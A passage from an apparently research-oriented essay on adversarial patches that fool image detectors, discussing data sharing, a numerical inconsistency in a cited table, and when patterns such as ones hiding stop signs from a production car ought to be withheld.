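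Publishing the original photographs and the score for each one, including those for controls and failures, lets others recalculate the result. Niederhut's table on image compression gives an ASR of 83% for one setting alongside a mean confidence score of 0.84. These can't both be right, because he counted a missed person as a score of zero, so with 83% of frames missed the mean could not exceed 0.17. The neighbouring results suggest a misplaced decimal point, but confirming this would require the score for each frame.

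Shrestha and colleagues say in their data statement that they have archived nearly all of this: the simulated images, the measured printer colours, every patch with its settings and loss history, the result for each vehicle image and the photographs from the physical trial. Researchers could use these records to answer questions that the paper leaves open, such as what produced the 12.1% simulated rate.

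### The case for withholding a pattern

Releasing a working pattern also gives it to people who may misuse it. Niederhut notes that evading a detector can protect someone's privacy but also help an intruder enter a sensitive area. Swearingen worries that camera operators will train their models on his patterns, but that is a reason to release them if the aim is better detectors. Retraining on more varied patches greatly improved one of the defences in the 2025 benchmark.

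The risk of publishing an adversarial pattern depends on which detectors it can fool. Niederhut's pattern for YOLOv2 fooled that detector in 89% of frames but never fooled YOLOv3 or Faster R-CNN. Publishing it gives little help to someone trying to evade a camera without knowing which detector it uses, and if it were withheld, other researchers could not check the 89% figure. The case for releasing most patches made against old public detectors is therefore strong.

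The two patches that hid a stop sign from production car C2 call for a different approach, because anyone with the files might be able to make the same model miss a real sign, and drivers can't replace the detector in their car. It makes sense to give the files to the manufacturer and to a second laboratory that agrees not to share them, and to publish the test settings, the controls and the result of every run. Publishing a clear picture of either patch would undermine this arrangement. A picture may be too poor for a fair replication, as Niederhut's shirts show, but an attacker can keep adjusting a copy made from it until it works.
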